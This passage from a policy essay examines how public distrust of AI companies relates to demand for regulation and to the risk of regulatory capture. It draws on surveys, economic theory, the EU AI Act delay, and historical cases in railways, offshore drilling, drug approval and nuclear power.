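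| Bullock and colleagues | AI regulation | More regulation | Less regulation |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | AI regulation | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Distrust of companies is the better predictor of support for regulation in most of these studies. Pitlik and Kouba found that confidence in companies had about six times as much influence as confidence in the state, while general distrust of other people had no clear effect of its own. They also dispute that distrustful people always want more government intervention, because in their data those who trust the state even less than companies may want less of it.

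Greater confidence in companies clearly went with less demand for regulation in 125 of Czeglédi's 289 surveys, and with more in only 14. The clear results for confidence in government split almost evenly, with 57 in one direction and 66 in the other. In Aghion and colleagues' explanation, voters know about corruption but judge that regulation is worth it. Czeglédi instead thinks people commit the "nirvana fallacy" by comparing a flawed market with a flawless government. In his view, they judge companies by their motives and don't count a regulator's likely failures against regulation. If he is right, people now calling for an AI regulator may be unprepared for the mistakes it would make.

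Czeglédi also found that distrust of companies raises demand for regulation more in individualist countries, where people put more weight on looking after themselves and their families. The United States scores very high on the measure of individualism he used, so Americans' distrust of AI companies should raise demand for regulation more than the same distrust would in less individualist countries.

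Lundgren and Tallberg's result seems to contradict this, since how risky people thought AI was predicted whether they thought it needed regulation, but their trust in technology companies didn't. The model can accommodate this because the expected damage from free entry is (1 − α)e, the share of harmful businesses multiplied by the harm each one does. If e were 10 instead of 2, free entry would have a payoff of −0.5 even with 90% of people civic, and voters would choose regulation. Similarly, someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may want strict rules even for companies she considers honest.

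The study's statistical method may also hide some of the effect of distrust, because it compares people who see the same amount of risk in AI. If distrust of companies increases support for regulation by making AI seem riskier, this comparison leaves out that part of the effect. The study's questions were also about technology companies in general, and people may think differently about AI developers.

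There is experimental evidence that how much harm people expect from AI affects their demand for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly varied what 2,142 Americans read about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and reduced their support for regulation. The experiment changed beliefs about the technology and its environmental effects, so it doesn't show how greater trust in AI companies would affect that support.

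Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment on the kind of regulation people want. They showed respondents pairs of proposals with randomly chosen features and asked which they preferred. People chose proposals meant to protect safety over those meant to promote innovation by a margin of 12 percentage points. Respondents in both the United States and Britain also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology companies, but this preference was only about a quarter as large. Even company-written rules got more support than opposition on average. Many people who want AI safety rules may therefore accept rules that the industry designs, at least when they hear only a short description.

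Distrust may also make compromise harder. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) used data on up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that those who trusted others held more moderate views on government intervention. A distrustful public could therefore include more people who want almost no regulation and more who want a great deal, and an average would not show this split.

### Whether regulation raises or lowers trust

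Aghion and colleagues looked for the effect of regulation on trust in the former communist countries after 1989. In their model, communism is a ban on private business. Replacing the ban with a system in which officials grant permission to do business creates new opportunities for bribery, and trust falls.

Much of the paper's evidence agrees with this. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose 7.7 percentage points more in former communist countries than in other developed countries. Distrust of civil servants rose about 12.5 points more, and hostility to competition also grew more. Distrust of companies and of other people appeared to rise more too, but those differences could be due to chance.

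Economies were collapsing at the same time, which could have reduced trust by itself, though Aghion and colleagues report that unemployment, growth and inequality explained much less of the change in attitudes to government control. More importantly, trust fell while the state was giving up control, so these countries show that deregulation can damage trust where it is already low, but not that a new safety rule would.

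The Marginal Revolution post *Regulation and Distrust* applied the model to the United States and suggested that the country was falling into the trap of rising distrust and regulation. Calcagno and Jackson, in *Social Trust and Regulation*, looked for such a cycle in American data from 1972 to 2017. They measured regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in the rules, and trust by the share of people who said that most others can be trusted. They then tested whether changes in one helped predict later changes in the other.

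Trust fell by about 1% two years after an unusually large increase in rules. Changes in trust didn't predict the total number of rules, so that half of the cycle was missing overall, although it did appear in finance. In mining, trust instead rose in the second and third years after an increase in rules. Mining rules are the closest of these to AI safety rules because they deal with physical danger. But few people follow mining regulation, so it is hard to see how it could change how much people trust strangers. The calculation for all industries also estimates 21 numbers for each outcome from only 41 years of data, so it can easily find patterns that are due to chance.

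Calcagno and Jackson also describe a laboratory experiment by Rietz and colleagues on games in which players must decide whether to trust each other. Minimum standards of behaviour did damage when players already trusted one another. When trust was failing, rules could help, but only if they were very restrictive. If this carries over to AI, where most people already distrust the companies, a weak disclosure law might do little for trust and a strict one might do more. But players in a game can see at once whether a rule works, while the public may never learn what an AI auditor found.

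Greenberg's *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* reports on a survey of 3,513 Britons by two British research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Seventy-two percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Respondents were predicting their own feelings, and they may be wrong about how they would react to an actual law. Regulation might also make people more comfortable with AI without making them trust AI companies more, just as someone who distrusts a restaurant's owner may still eat there happily because she trusts the health inspector.

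## How an unpopular industry can still capture its regulator

Large majorities want stricter rules for AI, but a majority can lose to a few companies with more at stake. Tobacco companies held off federal regulation of cigarettes for decades after most people knew that smoking kills. The usual explanation is that a rule matters a great deal to the companies that pay for it and very little to each person it protects. The economist Mancur Olson set out this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

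### The collective action problem

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 100 million people. The total cost is $500 million and the total benefit is $1 billion, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test. Now suppose a $10 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth 20% of $100 million, or $20 million, to each company. Any one of the five would come out ahead by paying for the whole campaign.

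The people who would benefit could fund an equally effective campaign for the rule with 10 cents each. Each would come out ahead, because a 20-percentage-point better chance of getting $10 is worth $2. But one person's 10 cents makes no visible difference, and she gets the protection whether or not she pays. Most people therefore leave it to others, and the campaign never starts.

Companies have this free-rider problem too. If the campaign cost $30 million, no company would pay for it alone, though all five would gain by paying $6 million each. But five companies can see which of them hasn't paid and pressure it to, which 100 million people can't do. Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can offer members something extra, such as cheap insurance, and then lobby as a secondary activity.

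Taken literally, the theory predicts less public action than we see, since many people give money to environmental groups and other causes with diffuse benefits. Distrust also helps the majority, because a voter who knows nothing about audit rules can oppose whatever the AI companies support without reading the bill. But she still has to hear about the rule, and the benefits of frontier safety rules are unusually hard to notice because nobody learns which accident a rule prevented.

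### Who pays and who benefits

Companies may also want to be regulated. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry often prefers limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter the market to share the cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since it was created in 1938.

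Stigler argued that voters tolerate regulation that favours an industry because elections are rare and cover every issue at once, so people know little about most issues. He thought that in a direct vote, informed voters would have rejected the oil import quotas of his time, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. But a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten rich enemies and gains few votes. AI companies can make the same threat through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections.

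Stigler tested his theory on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to them. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so were less threatened by trucks. All three predictions held, and the three factors together explained half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. His test on occupational licensing gave weaker results, with more than half of the estimates statistically insignificant.

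That second test found that licensed occupations were less often employed by businesses, which have a reason and the means to fight licensing. Some AI companies lobby for rules, and a licensing scheme that kept out smaller rivals would fit Stigler's theory well. But many of these companies' customers are large businesses that would object to higher prices, which may limit the rules the companies can get.

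In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four types, by whether their costs and their benefits each fall on a few people or on many. Stigler's examples all belong to one type.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: someone rouses the public against an industry, as in car safety |
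| **Many pay** | Client politics: an industry gets a favour that few people notice, such as limits on new airlines | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most benefit, as with Social Security |

Frontier safety rules mostly fit Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics, since a handful of companies would pay for them and almost everyone would be a little safer. Wilson thought such rules pass when a skilled campaigner uses a scandal or disaster to make legislators afraid of siding with the industry, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Distrust makes the campaigner's job easier because the industry already has few allies. The danger of capture comes after the law passes, when the campaigner takes up another cause and the public forgets, while the companies keep dealing with the agency every week.

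Changing a rule can change the kind of politics it produces. A disclosure law costs large developers little if they already do what it requires, and if it also burdens smaller competitors, it starts to look like client politics. A rule that made AI companies pay publishers for training data would set two organised industries against each other.

### Quiet politics

Even when an issue is well known, voters may ignore the details that decide how strict a rule is. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers mostly got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. Voters weren't following the subject, so politicians gained little by learning about it and relied on business for expertise. Managers had more trouble getting their way on executive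 pay, which angered voters. Culpepper concluded that business does best when voters pay little attention to an issue, especially if private or informal bodies make the decisions.

People can care a lot about AI and still never hear about these parts of AI law:

- **Thresholds.** Under the American state laws, a developer whose training stays below the computing threshold has no duties, however dangerous its model is.
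- **Definitions.** California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident leaves out any theft of a model's weights that injures nobody.
- **Audit standards.** Somebody has to decide what proves the competence that Illinois demands of auditors, and how much evidence an auditor must see.

Since polls find nearly as much support for weak rules as for strong ones, a legislator can pass a law with weak definitions and claim to have done what voters want. Few voters would know the difference, and the people most likely to read the definitions are company lawyers and a few safety groups. An accident could change that. If thieves stole a frontier model and the developer had no duty to tell anyone because the law's definition of an incident didn't cover the theft, that definition would be news the next day.

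### What counts as proof

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. Later writers used it freely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers see capture in almost any regulatory failure, and they ask for three kinds of evidence:

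1. An account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited from a policy isn't enough to establish that it captured the regulator, because every policy benefits someone.

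Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak if industry influence makes regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it. It is strong if the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely. If lobbying reduced the net benefit of the rule in the earlier example from $500 million to $200 million, the capture would be weak. If it left only paperwork that cost $100 million and produced $50 million in benefits, the capture would be strong. In the conclusion to the same book, they suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

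Stigler worried about industries that use regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They think weakening rules or enforcement is less likely to count as capture when elected legislators do it openly, because voters can respond at the next election.

### Railways and the Interstate Commerce Commission

American farmers and merchants had good reasons to resent the railroads of the late nineteenth century. Railroads often charged more for a short trip where they had no competitors than for a longer trip where they had some, and they gave secret rebates to large customers. Several Midwestern states limited rates in the 1870s. The Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate interstate journeys, and Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year.

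The Act required railroads to publish their rates and keep them reasonable, and it banned rebates. It restricted charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one, and prohibited pooling, in which competing railroads divided traffic or income among themselves. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first federal agency of its kind.

Historians disagree about whether the railroads wanted federal regulation. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Gabriel Kolko argued that they were its main supporters, because price wars were ruining them and their private cartels kept collapsing. The Interstate Commerce Act's ban on pooling doesn't fit his theory well, since many railroad managers wanted legal pools more than anything else. Edward Purcell replied in 1967 that businessmen of all kinds had taken whichever side suited their interests. In 1989 the political scientists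 Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast described the Act as a compromise that served both railroads and short-distance shippers at the expense of long-distance shippers. Railroads and their customers both clearly influenced the law.

Those who think the Interstate Commerce Commission was captured from the start often quote an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that created the commission. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to side more with the railroads as it aged. Olney had seen that a weak regulator can protect an unpopular industry by making people think someone is in control. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter is only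 a prediction by someone with a stake in the outcome, and doesn't show what the commission did.

For a time the prediction was wrong. In 1897 the Supreme Court took away most of the ICC's control over rates, in cases the railroads fought. But Congress gave the ICC the power to set maximum rates in 1906 and to suspend increases in 1910. The ICC then refused increases the railroads badly wanted, and the historian Albro Martin later blamed it for depriving them of investment.

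The commission became more protective after 1920, when Congress told it to let railroads earn a fair return. In 1935 Congress also put it in charge of interstate trucking. Stigler reports that the number of licensed trucking and bus companies fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the total number of applications for licences grew by about 43,000. He thought it pointless to scold the commissioners for favouring the carriers, since the commission's political support came from them.

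The trucking rules meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture better than the Act of 1887 does. Customers paid more because the rules kept new companies out, and established truckers fought to keep the limits when Congress moved to remove them in the late 1970s. Congress lifted most of them in 1980 and abolished the ICC at the end of 1995. If this was capture, it came decades after the public anger that created the agency, and the agency long outlasted that anger.

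### Offshore drilling and the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, had conflicting jobs from its creation in 1982. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their income, and inspected their rigs for safety. Stricter safety rules could slow the drilling that brought in the money.

In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a British oil platform, killed 167 people. Three years later the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling in the United States, considered requiring every offshore operator to have a formal system for managing safety. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, wrote a voluntary standard, and MMS left it voluntary. In 2009 the agency proposed making a few parts of it compulsory, and companies objected.

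Some officials also had improper ties to the industry. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in a Colorado office had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sex and used drugs with company employees. A 2010 report found that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted trips and sports tickets, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

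On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while drilling a well for BP. Eleven workers died, and federal scientists estimated that 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. Carpenter and Moss quote a newspaper columnist who called the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, "a rubber stamp for BP".

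Carpenter and Moss think capture was plausible here but not proven. They compare the evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which is reason to question the son but not enough to convict him. The staff in the Colorado scandal, for instance, sold oil for the government and had nothing to do with rig safety. In another chapter of the same book, Christopher Carrigan argues that MMS was largely doing what politicians asked. Presidents and Congress wanted more oil and more revenue, and much of the public supported offshore drilling when fuel prices were high in 2008.

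The safety management rule is better evidence of capture than the parties. The industry opposed a compulsory system, offered a substitute, and got its way for 19 years. A short-staffed agency with a revenue target might have acted just as late without being captured, so capture is likely but not certain. Any capture was corrosive and probably weak, since the agency's inspections still did some good.

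The disaster changed the rules quickly. The department suspended deepwater drilling for more than four months and made the industry's safety standard compulsory before the end of October 2010. By October 2011 it had replaced MMS with separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety. In 2016 it tightened the rules for blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. By 2019 public attention had faded, and the department relaxed parts of those rules, as the industry had asked. It restored some of the earlier requirements in 2023. Congress never passed a major new offshore safety law, so much of the reform depended on who ran the department.

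### The European Union's delay of AI Act duties

The EU postponed part of its AI Act in 2026 after a long campaign by companies. The postponed rules require companies with "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, to manage risks and meet standards for accuracy and transparency. Most of these rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Act's rules for general-purpose models are separate and matter more for frontier safety.

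Pressure to delay the EU's AI Act came from both governments and companies. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" European regulation, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland raised a possible pause at a ministers' meeting on June 5, and that the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years. In July the EU AI Champions Initiative published a letter asking for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The heads of companies including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral signed it.

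The European Commission at first kept to its timetable, then proposed a delay in November 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares that proposal with what technology companies and their trade associations had requested. The two campaign groups also report that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the industry only part of what it wanted.

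| Request | Who asked | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Pause high-risk duties for two years | Company leaders in the July letter | 16 months' delay for listed uses, 12 months for AI built into products |
| Start high-risk duties only 12 months after technical standards or guidance are ready | DigitalEurope and CCIA, two trade associations | Fixed start dates: December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 |
| Pause duties on general-purpose models | Company leaders in the July letter | No pause; the duties had begun in August 2025 |
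| Abolish the public register of AI systems | DigitalEurope | Registration stays, with less information for some systems |
| Allow sensitive personal data to be used against bias in all AI systems | Google | Allowed where strictly necessary, with safeguards |

The companies got only part of what they wanted on the public register. A company may decide that its own system isn't high-risk, even if it is used in a sensitive area. The original Act required the company to record that decision in the register so that others could challenge it. DigitalEurope wanted the whole register abolished, and the Commission proposed dropping only this requirement. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept the requirement in a simpler form.

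Other changes got less attention. Under the new definition, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count as performing a safety function, so less of the AI inside products is high-risk. The later start also made an older exemption more valuable by giving companies more time to qualify for it. A company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

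The same law bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Legislators added a strict rule on the subject that had angered the public and delayed other rules that few people had heard of, much as Culpepper's theory predicts.

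The EU's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late and many national authorities weren't ready. Whether the delay was in the public interest depends mainly on those standards. If companies could not have known what compliance required, starting on time might have cost a lot and protected few people. Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* reports that more than 130 civil society groups and unions opposed reopening the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks that use AI welcomed the extra time.

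The industry's intent is easy to prove because companies published their requests, but its effect is harder to prove. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) notes that in June, before the July letter, the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance were late. Governments were also asking for a pause. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found a match between the companies' requests and the Commission's proposals. Capture would produce such a match, but the Commission could also have written the same text because it agreed with the companies for its own reasons.

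The way the law passed is also evidence against capture. Parliament approved the final version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and elected legislators removed some of the concessions the industry had won from the Commission. The law also widened the powers of the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to cover more of the products that companies build on their own models. The Council of the European Union (2026) presented the package as part of a wider effort to simplify European law, which national leaders called for in 2024 and which also covers farming, chemicals and defence.

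On this evidence, the delay does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, though weak, corrosive capture remains possible. The Commission's attempt to drop part of the register is the most suspicious episode, because late standards don't explain why a company should stop disclosing its own decision. Company employees also sit on the committees that write the technical standards. The case for capture would be much stronger if records showed that these employees had slowed the work on purpose, or if there were another delay in 2027 after the standards were ready.

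## Distrust that led to strict oversight: drugs and nuclear power

Drug companies and the nuclear power industry lost much of the American public's trust after the Second World War, and both came under strict oversight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves that it works, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a reactor. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes this as the usual pattern for a new technology, in which problems accumulate, the public demands intervention, and policymakers respond with rules. The history of drug regulation is less straightforward, because Congress spent three years hearing complaints about drug prices and then passed a strict law that did little about them.

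### How anger over prices became a safety law

In the 1950s prescription drugs became hard for many Americans to afford. In 1958 the Federal Trade Commission published a study of antibiotic makers' prices, patents and marketing (Wilkening, 2019, *The price of pills*). The next year Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat known for investigating organised crime, opened hearings on the drug industry as chair of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. He wanted to lower prices, partly by changing patent law.

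Witnesses described huge markups, but a former drug company executive also complained about misleading advertising and said that some of the products didn't work, a problem Kefauver hadn't been looking for. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it was effective, as FDA historian John Swann explains in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that would have given the FDA more control over drug testing. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the Kennedy White House didn't support it at first.

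Thalidomide saved the bill. A German company had introduced the drug as a sedative in 1956, and doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had just joined the FDA. If the agency didn't act within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Kelsey thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, so she returned the application as incomplete. Early in 1961 she learned that thalidomide could damage nerves. She then asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy, partly because she had studied how drugs cross the placenta. Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her.

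Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to a rare birth defect in which hands or feet grow directly from the shoulders or hips. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide. American newspapers barely covered the story until July 1962, when Kefauver's subcommittee leaked it to the Washington Post. The paper put Kelsey on its front page. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August and signed the bill in October.

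The new law required substantial evidence that a drug worked. It also gave the FDA more control over clinical trials, authority over prescription drug advertising and wider inspection powers. But Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*. The companies kept most of their freedom to set prices, even though Kefauver had started with a complaint about high prices that almost every patient shared.

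The political scientist Daniel Carpenter doubts that catastrophe alone produced the law. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, he calls the Post story "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". A former FDA employee who reviewed the book in Asterisk adds that the agency had helped draft the bill and that many leading experts had testified for reform. Kelsey's refusal gave reformers an official who had been right when a company was wrong. The victims' injuries were easy to see in photographs and so unusual that doctors could trace them to one drug.

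Carpenter thinks the FDA's use of the law changed the industry more than the law's text did. Officials decided what counted as substantial evidence and made the normal test a randomised trial, in which chance determines who gets the drug. The agency could order companies to act and refuse to let them sell a drug, but Carpenter particularly stresses its power to define terms such as "safety" and "efficacy". Companies had to plan years of research around those definitions.

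### What the drug law cost

Officials may have to answer to the victims if they approve a harmful drug, but they rarely have to answer for delaying a good one, because the patients it might have saved don't know what they missed. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this hidden harm. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, he weighed the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market against the loss of effective drugs that never reached it.

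Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs based on new chemical compounds each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic article in a libertarian magazine, reports Peltzman's conclusion that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing them, without making ineffective drugs less common. He estimated the net cost in preventable illness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

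The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and found about a third of them ineffective. Peltzman had inferred the value of drugs largely from demand for them, but doctors can go on prescribing a drug that does nothing. Patients therefore lost nothing when companies stopped introducing some of these drugs after 1962. The law also wasn't the only cause of the decline in new drugs. Economists found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen in Britain too, though by less. The law probably did keep some valuable drugs from patients, but Peltzman's estimate is too uncertain to show that the law did more harm than good.

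Other critics say the law wouldn't have stopped thalidomide. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that legislators used the drug as an excuse for rules that have caused deaths for six decades. Kelsey had already kept it off the market under the 1938 law. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* adds that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, so tests on the most common laboratory animals would have missed the danger.

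These critics have a point about the efficacy requirement, but they overlook how thalidomide reached Americans. Merrell distributed it as an experimental drug to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to 15,000 to 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. Swann counts about 17 affected babies in the United States, about 10 of them exposed through this supposed research. The 1962 law tightened control of such trials and required patients' informed consent.

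Estimates like Peltzman's had little effect on policy at the time. An essay on the website of the libertarian Cato Institute describes their "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers. The FDA changed more in the 1980s, when AIDS and cancer patients demanded earlier access to drugs. It let some patients without alternatives use experimental drugs and accepted evidence that could be gathered faster. People who were dying while they waited could put pressure on officials that statistical estimates could not. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

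### A regulator that also promoted nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* describes the difficulty of protecting the public without imposing rules that would hold back a new industry. The US offshore drilling regulator later had the same conflict between promotion and safety. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics said that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant locations were too weak.

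The AEC put its regulators under a separate director in 1961 and moved them to a different location in 1963. This didn't satisfy the critics, and in 1973 the commission asked for a legal separation. According to the NRC, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed by then that this was needed. On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC, and the NRC opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

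Congress acted without the pressure of a reactor disaster. Distrust of the AEC had become a problem for people who wanted more reactors, since few would believe safety assurances from an agency that promoted nuclear power. But in 1979, after the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power, investigators found some of the AEC's promotional attitudes among the new NRC's senior staff.

### Three Mile Island

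On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from a reactor. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College.

The Kemeny Commission blamed the operators' mistakes not only on the operators but also on the control room's design and a lack of clear instructions. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the unimportant ones, and nothing in the control room showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned that operators might wrongly turn off emergency cooling, as some had done in a previous incident.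 He asked for clear new instructions, but nobody sent them.

The reactor building contained most of the radiation. The commission discussed a projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. It found that the main health effect was mental stress. State and federal officials had given confused advice for days, and the governor had urged pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

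Three Mile Island had almost no visible victims, unlike thalidomide, which had thousands. But Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear power regulation. People saw that the company and the regulator didn't know what was happening inside the reactor.

The commission called for fundamental changes at the NRC and in the industry, but not for a halt to construction. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* sorts most of its recommendations into four themes: management involvement, standards of conduct, learning from experience, and professionalism. The NRC issued no new full-power operating licence for more than a year. It then required better training for operators, changes to control rooms, and evacuation plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant.

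The evacuation rule depended on local cooperation, which gave local opponents a new way to stop a plant. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that people could not safely evacuate the area around the nearly finished Shoreham plant, and it refused to help plan an evacuation. The NRC licensed the plant anyway, but by then its owner had agreed to close it. Shoreham cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

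### How nuclear operators policed each other

Nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect their own plants, though no law required them to. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on more than 100 interviews and found that safety practices had been appalling before the Three Mile Island accident. He credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed.

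INPO used several kinds of pressure:

- **Peer inspection.** Teams with experience of running reactors visited each plant, watched the staff at work and recommended changes.
- **Rankings.** INPO graded the plants and showed chief executives, in front of one another, how their own compared with the rest.
- **Insurance.** Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers, accepted only INPO members. It came to use the inspections in setting premiums.
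- **The regulator.** INPO could alert the NRC to a company that ignored its advice.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the last of these mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how INPO got the chief executive and chief operating officer of Peach Bottom's owner removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. INPO's peer pressure worked better when a public agency could close the plant.

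The companies had a strong reason to care about each other's mistakes. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 50 companies $1 billion in lost business and new regulation. One company could spend $20 million on training that cuts its chance of an accident by one percentage point. That reduction is worth only $10 million to the company, so it has no financial reason to pay for the training. But it is worth $500 million to all 50 together, so the other 49 have good reason to make the company do the training.

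Rees's title refers to this shared vulnerability. The public and the NRC had reacted to Three Mile Island as a failure of the whole industry, and another accident might have closed plants whose owners had done nothing wrong. Shared financial liability hadn't been enough to make the companies police each other. Since 1975, federal law had required every operator to contribute if an accident anywhere caused damage beyond a certain amount, but operators would pay only after the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that effective self-regulation began only after the companies had experienced a major accident and started paying premiums in advance.

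A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide damaging facts. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, such facts about both companies began to come out in court. Other nuclear companies pressed them to settle, and they did. INPO kept its plant reports confidential. This encouraged staff to be candid with inspectors, but the public couldn't check the results, so people who distrusted the industry had little reason to trust its private inspectors.

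INPO still operates, and it and NRC jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), an account of nuclear safety for other governments. AI companies also share a reputation, but they would find it harder to create an organization like INPO. Most nuclear companies in 1979 were regional monopolies that could share operating methods without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety technique may reveal how a model works.

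### Whether reactors became safer

American reactors broke down much less often after 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from about 56% to about 88% of what they could have generated at full power. Companies also had financial reasons to avoid breakdowns, but the timing and Rees's interviews suggest that regulators and INPO deserve much of the credit.

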